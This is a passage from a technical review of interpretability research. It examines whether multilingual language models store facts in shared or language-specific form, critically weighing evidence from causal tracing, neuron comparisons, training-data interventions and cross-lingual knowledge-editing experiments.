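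The models' training languages make this more interesting. Aya covers 23 languages, including all four in the traces. The main training languages of Llama and Mixtral include French and German but not Dutch, and Gemma's only listed language is English. The Dutch traces still resembled the others, so the similarity doesn't seem to require deliberate training on a language. (Gemma must have seen some Dutch, of course, or it couldn't answer in it.)

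The word "store" goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment restored whole hidden states. It can't separate MLP layers from attention, so it doesn't show whether the early MLP site recurs in these models. Part of the effect at the subject is also guaranteed. If "Canada" is a single token, restoring its vector before the first layer removes all the noise and brings back the whole answer. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about XGLM in *How Do Multilingual Models Remember?*, the first version of their tracing study. An effect in the lowest layers is to be expected, and the informative part is how far up the network the effect continues.

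The prompts also cover only one relation, in sentences built almost identically. "The capital of Canada is", "La capitale du Canada est", "Die Hauptstadt von Kanada ist" and "De hoofdstad van Canada is" all put the relation before the subject. The hidden state at "Canada" can therefore already reflect the request for a capital, which is impossible at "le" in the Space Needle prompt, where the subject comes first. The country's name is nearly the same in all four languages, and "Ottawa" is the same. A model that treated "Kanada" as a misspelling of "Canada" would produce similar traces without having learned much about German. Three of the languages are Germanic, and French is Romance. Schut and colleagues used Mandarin in other experiments, but not in the traces.

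### A separate MLP trace in six languages

A smaller experiment fills two of these gaps. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, traced 100 facts in Llama 3 8B in English, German, Dutch, Spanish, French and Chinese. They restored whole hidden states, and also restored MLP and attention outputs separately. In all six languages, restoring early-layer states at the last subject token had a strong effect, and in those layers the MLP outputs contributed more than attention.

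This is the closest match to the GPT-2 XL result in a larger set of languages, one of which shares neither a script nor a family with English. Sun and colleagues used the traces to choose layers 4 to 8 of 32 for editing, which is proportionally lower than the best MLP window in GPT-2 XL. *Moir* found its peak for Llama 3.1 8B at layer 4 using English prompts, so the low position probably comes from the model rather than the added languages.

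The traces appear in an appendix to a paper about editing, as a check before choosing layers. They are averages over a small sample, and Chinese, like English, puts the verb between subject and object. The result is good evidence that the early MLP site in Llama 3 isn't limited to European languages, but the traces don't cover the languages that are hardest to trace.

### Names that split into different numbers of tokens

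Tokenizers tend to cut English words into fewer pieces than words in other languages. Schut and colleagues counted the average number of tokens per word for several dozen common words:

| Model | English | French | Dutch | German | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 35B | 1.31 | 1.70 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.20 | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.62 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.39 | 2.03 | 2.09 | 2.12 | 1.80 |
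| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.31 | 2.11 | 2.19 | 2.25 | 3.52 |

These are mostly everyday words, but country names split in the same way. Suppose "Germany" is one token and the Dutch "Duitsland" is two, "Duits" and "land". In English, restoring the only subject token at the bottom of the network undoes all of the corruption, so the effect starts at its maximum and declines in higher layers. In Dutch, a restored low-layer state at "land" hardly identifies the country, because "Nederland", "Finland" and "Zwitserland" end the same way. The effect at the last subject token then starts small and grows as attention brings in information from "Duits". The Dutch peak would be in a higher layer even if the model retrieved "Berlin" in the same layer for both languages.

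Averaging makes this worse, because a map of average effects needs the same columns for every prompt. *Moir* fits each subject into three slots, with five positions before it and ten after. That is too few slots to give each token of "The Space Needle" its own column, since the name has four, while a one-token name has to be repeated or leave gaps. Schut and colleagues also used heuristics to line up prompts of different lengths, and they name tokenisation as a limitation. Comparing only names with the same number of tokens would be safer, although it might leave few facts in some languages.

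*Bridge Routing Heads* avoids much of the problem by keeping the main name in English in every prompt, so that "Stephen Harper" appears in the middle of a Korean or Japanese question. The researchers checked this choice by repeating their search for important attention heads with translated names. Of the heads first shortlisted as important in every language, 134 of 191 made the list again in Llama 3.1 70B, and 121 of 175 did in Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers attribute the changes to heads close to the cut-off. Even if that is right, English names are a poor choice for studying the early site, because such a study has to test whether the *Korean* name leads the model to the fact.

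### Objects that come before the verb

A decoder-only model has to predict the object from the words before it, but many languages don't put the object last. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" is "Marie Curie Varşova'da doğdu" in Turkish, or word for word "Marie Curie Warsaw-in was-born". If the prompt stops before "Varşova'da", it contains only "Marie Curie", which doesn't indicate that the missing word is her birthplace. A researcher can instead write "Marie Curie'nin doğduğu şehir" ("the city where Marie Curie was born"), but this is a noun phrase and a less ordinary way to state the fact.

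This makes the comparison unfair, because the English prompt resembles sentences that appear many times in the model's training data, while the Turkish one may resemble a heading or a crossword clue. A weaker trace in Turkish could be due more to the unusual wording than to the language.

Word order matters even when the object comes last. In the Chinese version of the Canada prompt, the country comes first, as in "Canada's capital is", so the state at the country's name can't yet contain information from the word "capital". It can in the French version, where "capital" comes before the country. English allows both orders, so a simple control is to trace "The capital of Canada is" and "Canada's capital is" in the same model and measure how far the peak moves before comparing either with Chinese.

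Phrasing prompts as questions avoids the need for an object-final sentence. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, every prompt is a question in the test language followed by the English word "Answer:", so the model always answers after the same token. Qian and Scherrer similarly patch only at a fixed token in their template. This works well for studying the end of a prompt, but it doesn't align the tokens of the subject. *Bridge Routing Heads* also had to add an instruction to answer briefly, because without it the models drifted into a multiple-choice format. An English word just before the answer might also encourage a model to answer in English.

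### Noise and unequal confidence

The same noise can appear to do very different amounts of damage in two languages. Take the simplified case with only two possible answers, where the probability depends on the right answer's lead in logits. Suppose the lead is 4 in English and 1 in Dutch, and noise lowers both by 3:

| | Clean probability | Probability with noise | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
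| English | 98% | 73% | 25 points |
| Dutch | 73% | 12% | 61 points |

In English the model still gets the answer right, so a restoration can recover little. The noise would have to lower the lead by 6 instead of 3 to bring English down to 12% as well.

Schut and colleagues dealt with this by ensuring that the probabilities of all noised prompts fell below a set threshold. They point out that a language in which the model is more confident may need stronger noise. This makes the corrupted runs more alike in probability, but the noise then differs between languages, and stronger noise puts the model in a less natural state. Keeping the noise constant avoids that difference but leaves the corrupted runs less alike in probability. Reporting results for several noise levels in each language would at least show whether the position of the peak depends on the noise level.

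*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that causal tracing effects tend to be more sharply localised for facts the model is confident about. If a model is usually less confident in Korean than in English, its Korean facts may look more spread out even if the same layers retrieve facts in both languages. A fairer comparison would match facts by clean probability, as that study did when it compared different models.

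A model may assign a low probability to the expected answer because it favours an answer in another language. A model that continues a Dutch prompt about Belgium's capital with "Brussels" instead of "Brussel" has produced the right city, but an experiment that tracks only the Dutch spelling would count some of that knowledge as missing. Schut and colleagues did not correct this language confusion because doing so could have changed the behaviour they wanted to study.

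### Facts that the model already knows

Because researchers usually trace only facts that a model gets right, the sample differs from language to language. Using only facts that the model knows in every language would solve this, but it can leave almost nothing. Bandarkar and colleagues asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B 783 difficult questions from three datasets, in 12, 31 or 42 languages depending on the dataset:

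| Result across languages | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 9 | 6 |
| Sometimes right | 482 | 419 |
| Always wrong | 292 | 358 |

All the questions with consistently right answers came from the 12-language dataset. The questions were hard by design, and models would do far better on the capitals of well-known countries. That is also a reason to be cautious about the capital-city traces, because the facts that a model gets right in many languages are probably the most frequent ones in its training text, and it may process obscure facts differently.

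A correct answer is also less reliable evidence of knowledge in some languages than in others. Bandarkar and colleagues found that answers to the same question varied much more from run to run in languages with less training text. Asking each question several times and keeping only facts with stable answers would reduce this problem.

The number of facts a model appears to know also depends on the test format. *Bridge Routing Heads* kept a question only if the model knew both of the facts it combines and couldn't answer when part of the question was missing. For Qwen 2.5 72B, this left 8,960 questions in Spanish but only 2,654 in Chinese, although Chinese is one of the model's main languages. The gap more plausibly comes from the English names inside the Chinese questions, or from the rules for matching answers, than from Qwen knowing three times as many facts in Spanish.

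Bandarkar and colleagues, like Qian and Scherrer, use a model's failures as data, so neither method needs a fact that the model knows in both languages. Qian and Scherrer still had to select their examples, though, and had to define "good" and "bad" translations separately for each language pair, because a single threshold would have removed some pairs or let in cases with hardly any difference in quality.

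### Translated templates

In French and German, as in Turkish, a fixed template can clash with the name in its slot. If a translation system turns "The capital of [X] is" into "La capitale de [X] est", the French sentence is right for Cuba but wrong for Canada ("du Canada"), France ("de la France") and the United States ("des États-Unis"). German has the same problem with Switzerland, which needs an article ("der Schweiz"). English has far fewer such cases, so the errors occur mainly in the languages being compared with it.

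Even a perfect translation changes the wording, and that alone can move a trace, as in the Eiffel Tower examples from Benz and colleagues. Fierro and colleagues tried every available template for each fact and, if several gave the right answer, picked one at random. The English and Turkish traces of the same fact could therefore use templates that aren't translations of each other. Much of this variation should average out over hundreds of facts, but it may not in the languages with the fewest usable facts.

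English paraphrases provide a baseline for comparing languages. If two English wordings of a fact give results that differ as much as those for an English and a Turkish wording, there is no reason to attribute the difference to Turkish. *Bridge Routing Heads* uses templates written for each language and takes most names from Wikidata, so it doesn't have to translate individual questions. This removes one source of error, but the templates still have to fit every name.

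### Newer models and more distant languages

Schut and colleagues traced four models, all from 2024. Researchers traced newer open-weight models in 2026, but mainly with English prompts. For example, *Moir* and a study by Lu and colleagues both include Qwen3 models, but neither compares languages.

The 2026 experiments with more distant languages mostly measure what happens at the end of the prompt. Qian and Scherrer include Kashmiri and Khmer, but they study translation and reading comprehension. *Bridge Routing Heads* comes closer to factual recall. The researchers copied MLP outputs at the final token between questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They plotted the effect of copying against the layer for each of the 20 combinations of source and target language, then calculated how similar the 20 curves were.

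How closely the curves correlate depends almost entirely on the measure. With KL divergence, the average correlation was 0.989 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.936 in Qwen 2.5 72B. With the change in the logit of the model's original answer, it was only 0.02 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. The researchers take the high correlations as consistent with MLP layers that store facts independently of language.

Neither set of numbers is strong evidence about stored facts. The KL curves all stay near zero in the early layers, climb steeply after about layer 60 of 80 and jump at the last layer. Any curves with this shape will correlate strongly, and interventions near the output often have large effects whatever the task. The logit curves are close to zero in most layers, so small random differences can produce a low correlation. The experiment also leaves the subject intact and changes nothing at its tokens, so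 it can't test the early site in either model.

A direct test would trace MLP outputs at the subject in a recent model, using Korean or Turkish facts matched to English ones by confidence and token count. All the parts of this experiment exist, but none of these studies combines them all.

### Training mixtures with and without English

The traces might also be similar because Aya, Llama, Mixtral and Gemma all learned from large amounts of English, and better prompts wouldn't rule this out. The models might convert every question into something close to English and retrieve the answer from there. Schut and colleagues found some evidence for this with the logit lens. When the models wrote Mandarin, an English equivalent appeared in the intermediate layers for 41% of words in Aya and 71% in Gemma.

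Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models to test whether shared processing depends on English. The models had 12 layers, 177.6 million parameters and a design similar to GPT-2. The share of English in the training text ranged from 90% down to 20%, with the rest split equally between German, French, Arabic and Chinese. Another model was trained without English, on text that was 25% each of the other four languages.

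They didn't use causal tracing. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time. The transcoder computes

z(l) = ReLU(E(l) · x(l) + b(l))

m̂(l′) = Σ D(l→l′) · z(l) + c(l′), summed over all layers l up to l′

Here x(l) is the input to the MLP in layer l, z(l) lists how active each feature is, and m̂(l′) is the imitation of the MLP output in layer l′. E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. So a feature found in layer 3 can contribute to the MLP output of layer 3 and every later layer.

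The researchers then gave each feature f a multilingual score:

H(f) = −Σ p log p / log 5

where p is one language's share of the text passages that activate the feature, and the sum runs over the five languages. A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, one that responds equally to two scores 0.43, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1.

In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model without English had the same pattern, with its peak in layers 5 and 6. Middle layers can therefore develop shared features for French, German, Arabic and Chinese without English to connect them.

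Harrasse and colleagues conclude that the shared middle layers are a property of the architecture, not a result of one language's dominance. The claim about architecture is too broad to rest on one small design, and their own 4-layer models didn't show the pattern. English also has some influence, since the overlap between its features and those of other languages grew from 77% to 84% as its share of the training text increased. But the model without English shows that shared features don't require an English-dominated model.

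The study also illustrates how tokenisation can affect a model's processing as well as its measurement. The tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of text in each language but still split many Arabic words into small fragments. Much of the computation in the first layers, up to layer 3, then went into putting the words back together. A later peak in an Arabic trace could therefore reflect a real delay in recognising the subject, even if the model retrieves facts in the same way afterwards.

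The experiment is an incomplete control for causal tracing. A feature that responds to all five languages may detect a topic or a grammatical pattern without supplying any fact, and the scores come from general text. Harrasse and colleagues also mapped how features influence one another in individual prompts, such as one about the four seasons, but they did not corrupt a subject and restore the answer. Shared features in layers 5 and 6 therefore don't imply an early MLP site there.

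Harrasse and colleagues have released the models, so others could trace the same facts in the versions with 90%, 20% and no English. That would also come close to the clean test needed to explain Qwen's early attention effect. The main obstacle is that the models are about an eighth the size of GPT-2 XL and may store too few facts to trace.

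## Whether languages share stored facts or only the same layers

Causal tracing of Llama 3 in six languages points to MLP layers at similar depths, but a single MLP layer is large enough to hold many separate copies of a fact. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output matrix of one MLP layer turns 14,336 neuron activations into 4,096 numbers, so it has about 59 million weights.

### One entry or two

Let k(en) be the neurons' responses at the end of "Space Needle" in an English prompt, k(tr) the responses in a Turkish prompt, and v an output that favours Seattle. Suppose both keys have length 1. If they are identical, one entry in the matrix serves both languages:

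W = v k(en)ᵀ

If they are at right angles, the matrix needs two entries:

W = v k(en)ᵀ + v k(tr)ᵀ

The layer outputs v for both the English and Turkish prompts, whether the languages share one entry or have separate ones. Causal tracing restores that output, so it can't distinguish the two cases, but changing the weights can. If researchers subtract v k(en)ᵀ, the English fact disappears in both cases, while the Turkish fact survives only if it has its own entry.

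In a real model the keys probably overlap in part, so sharing is a matter of degree and may vary from fact to fact.

### Neurons that respond to the same fact

Researchers can look for shared entries by comparing which neurons are active when a model recalls the same fact in different languages. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024) made this comparison in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, using multilingual BERT (mBERT), a 12-layer encoder that Google trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages. Their facts came from mLAMA, a set of 37,498 fill-in-the-gap items. They also measured the factual accuracy of a second encoder, XLM-R, but the neuron results cover only mBERT.

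The model got only 19.1% of the facts right in English, 16.9% in Italian and 1.3% in Japanese. Accuracy on one-token answers was about 15% in both Japanese and Italian, so much of the Japanese deficit seems to come from answers that take several tokens.

For each fact that mBERT got right, Zhao and colleagues compared every neuron's value at the gap with its average over other facts of the same relation, and kept the 50 neurons that deviated most. To compare two languages, they divided the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged 0.24 across the 30 languages with the highest accuracy and was 0.21 for English and Chinese. With 50 neurons per list, two languages therefore shared about 19 on average, and English and Chinese shared about 17.

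Individual facts varied a good deal. When mBERT filled in where William Pitt the Younger had worked, English and German produced similar patterns, and so did Indonesian and Malay, but the two pairs looked different from each other. Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of fact:

| Kind | Neurons in the two languages | How the model learned the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | different | separately in each language |
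| Shared | similar | from text in both languages |
| Transferred | similar | from text in one language only |

("Independent" means that each language has its own representation, not that the fact is stored in a language-neutral way.)

To find transferred facts, the researchers searched each language's Wikipedia for passages containing both the subject and the object. mBERT gave some right answers with no such passage, but many of these were easy to guess. The name "Sega Sports R&D" includes the owner, and a Korean name suggests that a person speaks Korean. After the researchers set such cases aside, some facts remained in languages such as Albanian, Slovenian and Galician. One example is that the programme *Crime & Punishment* first aired on NBC. The researchers' conclusion that transfer happens but is limited seems fair. If anything, the count of transferred facts is too high, since a search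 for exact names misses passages that use another form of the name.

The neuron lists are weaker evidence. Nineteen shared neurons out of 50 is far more than chance would produce among thousands, but some of them may respond to the answer word rather than the fact. Zhao and colleagues noticed that overlap between English and Chinese often came from words such as "Google", which appear in both. They measured neurons only at the gap, where the model writes the answer, so the comparison leaves out the subject's tokens. They also didn't switch any neurons off, so it's unclear which ones the answers depended on.

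### A shared format in the middle layers

The hidden states of decoder-only models suggest more sharing than mBERT's neurons do. Wang and colleagues, whose logit-lens results showed Llama 2 reaching an answer before translating it, also compared hidden states directly, using 2,619 facts in 12 languages for Llama 2 7B and seven for BLOOM 560M. The models' answers differed considerably between languages. In Llama 2, the overlap between correct answers was 89% for English and Spanish but 62% for English and Chinese. In BLOOM, the figures were 69% and 54%.

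The hidden states at the last token diverged much less. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, reached about 0.8 in the middle layers of both models. Some similarity is expected because every prompt ends with "The answer is:" or a translation of it, so the researchers also compared mismatched facts, such as the capital of Canada in one language and the capital of Spain in another. The mismatched pairs became less similar from layer 12 in Llama 2 and layer 15 in BLOOM, while the matched pairs stayed close until layers 28 and 19, respectively. The shared format therefore includes the particular answer as well as the request for a capital.

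Wang and colleagues attribute the divergent answers to the last layers, where the model switches to the language of the prompt. To test this, they replaced those layers with a single linear map for each language, fitted on 25 correctly answered examples per relation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, so the models had evidently computed some right answers that they then failed to output. But errors fell by only about 15% in each model, so either most errors have another cause or a linear map is too crude to correct them.

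The shared format is weak evidence that English and Turkish share stored facts. The matrix with separate English and Turkish entries also produces the same v for both, so everything computed from v would look alike. We would therefore expect similar hidden states after retrieval with either one store or two.

In *Bridging the Language Gap*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that all languages share the neurons that hold the facts, and that errors arise because attention fails to reach them. They asked Qwen2.5 7B two-step questions, such as which city is the capital of the actress Anna Faris's country of citizenship. The model answered "Washington" in English but "Toronto" in Italian. Many of the neurons that influenced the answers were the same across languages. One in layer 24, for example, responded to mentions of Washington, D.C. in English, Italian and Spanish text.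 When the researchers amplified the neurons for "America" tenfold in the Italian prompt and suppressed those for "Canada", the answer changed to "Washington".

This is good evidence that the model can use the same neurons to get from the United States to Washington when the prompt is in Italian. It is weak evidence about how the model stores Anna Faris's nationality, because the researchers supplied that fact. The result would have been the same if the model had stored her nationality only in a form that English prompts can reach.

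Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned the 40 attention heads they considered most important, using 2,000 Japanese examples. Average accuracy over eight languages rose from 15.3% to 18.6%. But tuning the 100 lowest-ranked heads raised it to 17.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on choosing the right heads. More than 80% of the answers were still wrong. Misdirected attention may well explain some failures, but this experiment doesn't show that it explains most of them.

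### Removing a subject from the Persian training text

Most well-known facts appear in the training text of many languages, so a right answer in Persian doesn't show whether the model learned the fact from Persian or English. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, separated the two by controlling the training data. They started with a 572-million-parameter English model trained on 187 billion tokens, then continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English to preserve what it had already learned.

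They chose 500 facts and made several versions of the Persian text. The strictest version leaves out every sentence that mentions the subject of any of these facts. To test a fact, they gave the model five possible objects and took as its answer the one that made the most probable sentence. The four wrong objects were deliberately plausible, such as other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace.

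| Persian text used in training | Persian accuracy | Persian accuracy on facts known in English | Persian accuracy on facts not known in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| All of it | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| No sentence with both subject and object | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| No sentence with the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
| Subject only in neutral filler sentences | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |
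| Random sentences removed | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |

The English-only model scored 26.0% in Persian, which is a better baseline than the 20% expected from random guessing. Training on all the Persian text added 20.6 percentage points. Training without any mention of the subjects added only 6.4 points, about a third as much. Removing a similar amount of text at random did not lower the score, so the smaller training set did not cause the drop.

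Some transfer did occur. With the subjects removed, Persian accuracy was 15.5 points higher on facts the model got right in English than on those it got wrong. In the English-only model, the difference was 3.4 points, so the 15.5-point gap can't come only from some facts being easier to guess.

Transfer depended heavily on how often a subject appeared in English. Among facts the model knew in English, accuracy stayed near the baseline for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46% to 51% for those with between 100,000 and 10 million. Facts about subjects from the Persian-speaking world hardly transferred. These subjects had a median of 284 mentions in the English text, compared with 196,000 for the others.

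Oji and colleagues conclude that transfer is very limited, and the evidence for this model is strong. It is less clear whether this means the model stores facts separately for each language. A model trained without Albert Einstein's name in Persian script may be unable to connect that name with what it learned about him in English. It could then store his place of death only once and still fail to retrieve it from the Persian name. When Oji and colleagues restored the names in neutral sentences, accuracy fell further. But those sentences contained little information to identify the person, and the repeated filler text may itself have reduced accuracy.

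The order of training may also matter. This model learned English first and then Persian, whereas models such as XGLM and EuroLLM learn many languages together. The study covers only one small model and one pair of languages with different scripts. Larger models, or pairs that share a script, such as English and Turkish, could show more transfer.

### Editing a fact in one language and asking in another

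Editing a model's weights tests more directly, at least in principle, whether two languages depend on the same stored fact. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) replaced known facts with false ones in each of 13 languages and checked whether the false answer also appeared in the other 12. They edited 500 facts per language in six models of about 7 billion parameters, mainly with MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers. They measured sharing as the percentage of successful edits in one language that also changed the answer in another.

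A model can answer correctly in two languages without an edit in one carrying over to the other. Among pairs of languages with different scripts, a fact that BLOOM 7B answered correctly in one language was also correct in the other 36% of the time on average, but only 8.4% of edits carried over. Script mattered most. Edits carried over more among Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian than between them and languages in Latin script, even though their correct answers overlapped more with those of the Latin-script languages.

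The effect of script may come more from how names are written than from how facts are stored, because ROME and MEMIT tie each edit to the subject's key. French and Italian often spell a name the same way, which gives the same tokens and probably a similar key, while the Hebrew spelling gives different tokens. Writing the name in the same script in every prompt would show how much of the effect remains.

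Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, examined why such edits fail. They edited facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, then tested the edits in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. They used ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that avoids changing the layer's response along the directions that ordinary keys use most.

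Their efficacy score follows the one Meng and colleagues used on CounterFact. It is the percentage of facts for which the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the original one. For Hindi, both the prompt and the two answers are in Hindi. The score ignores how large the difference is, so it helps to look as well at how far the edit shifted log(p(new)/p(old)). The table gives both for AlphaEdit in Llama on CounterFact:

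| Test language | Efficacy after an English edit | Shift after an English edit | Shift after an edit in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | 7.86 | 7.86 |
| German | 89.6% | 4.63 | 2.08 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 0.16 | 1.19 |

The efficacy scores make the transfer to Hindi, Urdu and Chinese look better than it was. A shift of 7.86 multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2,600, while a shift of 0.29 multiplies it by only 1.3. The paper doesn't report efficacy before editing, so the new answer may already have been the more probable one for many of these facts.

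The last column shows that AlphaEdit also had little effect in Hindi when the edit was in Hindi, so part of the drop comes from the method's weakness in that language. In German, the English edit worked better than the German one.

ROME gives a cleaner result on the zsRE questions. In Llama, English edits shifted the ratio by 0.94 in English and 0.37 in German, but by no more than 0.05 in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. Edits made in the test language shifted it by 1.08 to 1.36. So ROME can change these facts in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, but edits made in English have little effect in those languages.

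AlphaEdit in Gemma is an exception, because English edits had large effects in all four other languages. This probably isn't an example of shared facts, because an Urdu edit shifted the English ratio by 12.8 and the Urdu ratio by only 1.9, which looks more like a general disturbance of the model.

### How much of the edit reaches the other language

A ROME edit also gives other keys a share of the change, and Verma and colleagues compute that share for the same subject's name in another language. With k₁ as the English key and k₂ as the key in the other language, the share is

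α = (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

where C again describes the keys that the layer normally receives. If α is 1, the other language gets the whole change, and if α is 0, it gets none.

In Llama, α for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12 and fell to 0.21 by layer 20, where the researchers applied ROME. α stayed below 0.08 in every layer for Hindi and Urdu. It was 0.025 for Hindi at layer 20, so the Hindi name received about a fortieth of the change.

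Verma and colleagues relate this to how much the languages differ from English in structure. Script could explain it equally well, since German is the only one of the four that uses the Latin alphabet. Hindi and Urdu help separate the two explanations, because they have nearly the same grammar and everyday vocabulary but different scripts. With ROME in Llama, a Hindi edit shifted the Urdu ratio by less than 0.1, and an Urdu edit had just as little effect in Hindi. AlphaEdit's Hindi edits did affect Urdu, but its Chinese edits affected Urdu just as much. These results suggest that script matters more than grammar. Turkish would also test this, because it uses the Latin alphabet but differs greatly from English in grammar.

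A small α doesn't mean that the two keys have little in common. Take the invented keys (3, 1, 0) for English and (3, 0, 1) for Hindi. Their cosine similarity is 0.9. Now suppose that ordinary keys are often large in the first position, so that C has the entries 100, 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

α = (9/100) / (9/100 + 1) ≈ 0.08

ROME largely avoids the first position to protect other facts, so it ties the edit to the second, which only the English key uses. Training doesn't follow this rule, so the model's original weights could use what the two keys have in common and work in both languages. A single heavily used position couldn't identify the Space Needle, but a combination of many might.

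### The two parts of the gap

Even if the whole change reached the Hindi name, it might not be the change needed to edit the fact in Hindi. Let r₁ be the change that an English edit makes to the layer's output at the English name, and r₂ the change that a Hindi edit would make at the Hindi name. The English edit produces a change of αr₁ at the Hindi name, so the difference between the two edits there is r₂ − αr₁.

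Verma and colleagues split r₂ into a part along r₁ and a part at right angles to it, r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥. The squared gap, relative to the size of the English change, is then

‖r₂ − αr₁‖² / ‖r₁‖² = (γ − α)² + ‖r⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

The term (γ − α)² measures how far the edit's strength is from the right strength. The other term measures how much of the required change points in a direction the English edit doesn't contain.

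With invented numbers, let r₁ = (10, 0), r₂ = (4, 9) and α = 0.1. The component of r₂ along r₁ is 4, so γ = 4/10 = 0.4. The English edit produces αr₁ = (1, 0), which leaves a gap of (3, 9). The squared length of the gap, divided by that of r₁, is 90/100 = 0.90. This is the sum of (0.4 − 0.1)² = 0.09 and 81/100 = 0.81. Raising α to its ideal value of 0.4 would remove only the 0.09.

The measured values look much like this. The table gives averages for ROME at layer 20 of Llama, with the efficacy scores from CounterFact. The columns marked "aligned" show the results after the researchers fine-tuned layers 16 to 25 to make the hidden states for the same subject more alike across languages.

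| Language | γ | ‖r⊥‖/‖r₁‖ | α | α, aligned | Efficacy | Efficacy, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.86 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

Before the extra training, the right-angle term made up more than 90% of the squared gap in every language. Verma and colleagues conclude that it is the main obstacle to transfer. The results of the extra training fit this view, since α rose greatly but the right-angle term remained large, and efficacy clearly improved only in Urdu and Chinese. The extra training is a weak test, however, because ROME at this layer reached only 50.8% efficacy in English beforehand.

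A control experiment casts more doubt on the conclusion. For 21 facts, the researchers computed the same ratio, ‖r⊥‖/‖r₁‖, for an English paraphrase instead of a translation, and got 0.72. Reversing an English statement, as in "Y is the capital of X", gave 0.83, the same as translating it into German. The ratios for Urdu, Hindi and Chinese were higher, from 0.92 to 1.03, so changing the language does add to the mismatch, but most of the mismatch appears without any change of language.

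The CounterFact results for GPT-2 XL showed that ROME edits usually carry over to English paraphrases, so a large right-angle part can't by itself prevent an edit from carrying over. One reason may be that r₂ comes from a gradient search, which finds one change that produces the new answer when many others might work. In Hindi, the search also has to produce a different word from the English one. The right-angle part could then come largely from the language of the answer, even if both words name the same city. The size of the gap also correlated only weakly with how much worse an English edit did than one in the test language, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.22.

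### What a failed edit reveals about storage

The edits in Llama were also well above the layers that causal tracing identifies. Verma and colleagues edited layers 16 to 20 of 32 with AlphaEdit and layer 20 with ROME. They chose these layers by testing how well edits worked at several layers, not by tracing facts. In traces of Llama 3 models, the effect at the subject is strongest at around layers 4 to 8. In Gemma, ROME edited layer 32 of 34.

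Researchers choose which layer an editing method changes, and the fact may be stored in a different one. Suppose one entry in layer 5 of Llama supplies "Seattle" for both English and Hindi. An edit at layer 20 leaves that entry unchanged and adds "Paris" afterwards, whenever layer 20 receives the English key. If the Hindi key at layer 20 is different, the Hindi answer remains "Seattle" and the edit fails to transfer, even though the two languages share the stored fact.

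The low α values in the lower layers make this less likely, but the example with C shows why they don't rule it out. Verma and colleagues also checked 82 facts at seven layers from 4 to 28, choosing for each fact the layer where the right-angle part was smallest. Even there, its ratio averaged between 0.77 and 0.80. A single badly chosen layer therefore doesn't explain the mismatch, but the ratio doesn't measure where facts are stored. The researchers say their results don't rule out shared multilingual representations.

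Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, draw a bolder conclusion from similar evidence, suggesting that current models store multilingual knowledge in separate subspaces. In models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2, they found that the vectors for Chinese and English edits were nearly at right angles and that the two edits acted independently. When they edited the same fact to have one false answer in English and another in Chinese, the model produced both.

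The experiment shows that the model can hold different answers to the same question in different languages. It doesn't show that the original fact had two copies, because an editor can add a new entry for each language's key whether the model started with one entry or two. It would show two original copies only if the edits had changed the weights that supplied the old answer, and nobody has established that they did.

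Successful transfer is just as ambiguous. English and German prompts often spell a name the same way, so an English edit can override the German answer even if the model had stored the fact separately for each language.

Because edits can fail to transfer between languages, someone who corrects a fact in English can't assume that the model will now answer correctly in Hindi. Such failures also show that two languages can depend on the same layers and still respond differently to a change in them. To find out whether the languages share the stored fact, researchers would have to identify the weights that supply "Seattle" in English, remove that contribution without writing a new answer, and then ask the question in Hindi. They would need to run the same test with an English paraphrase for comparison, because even two English wordings may not depend on exactly the same weights.
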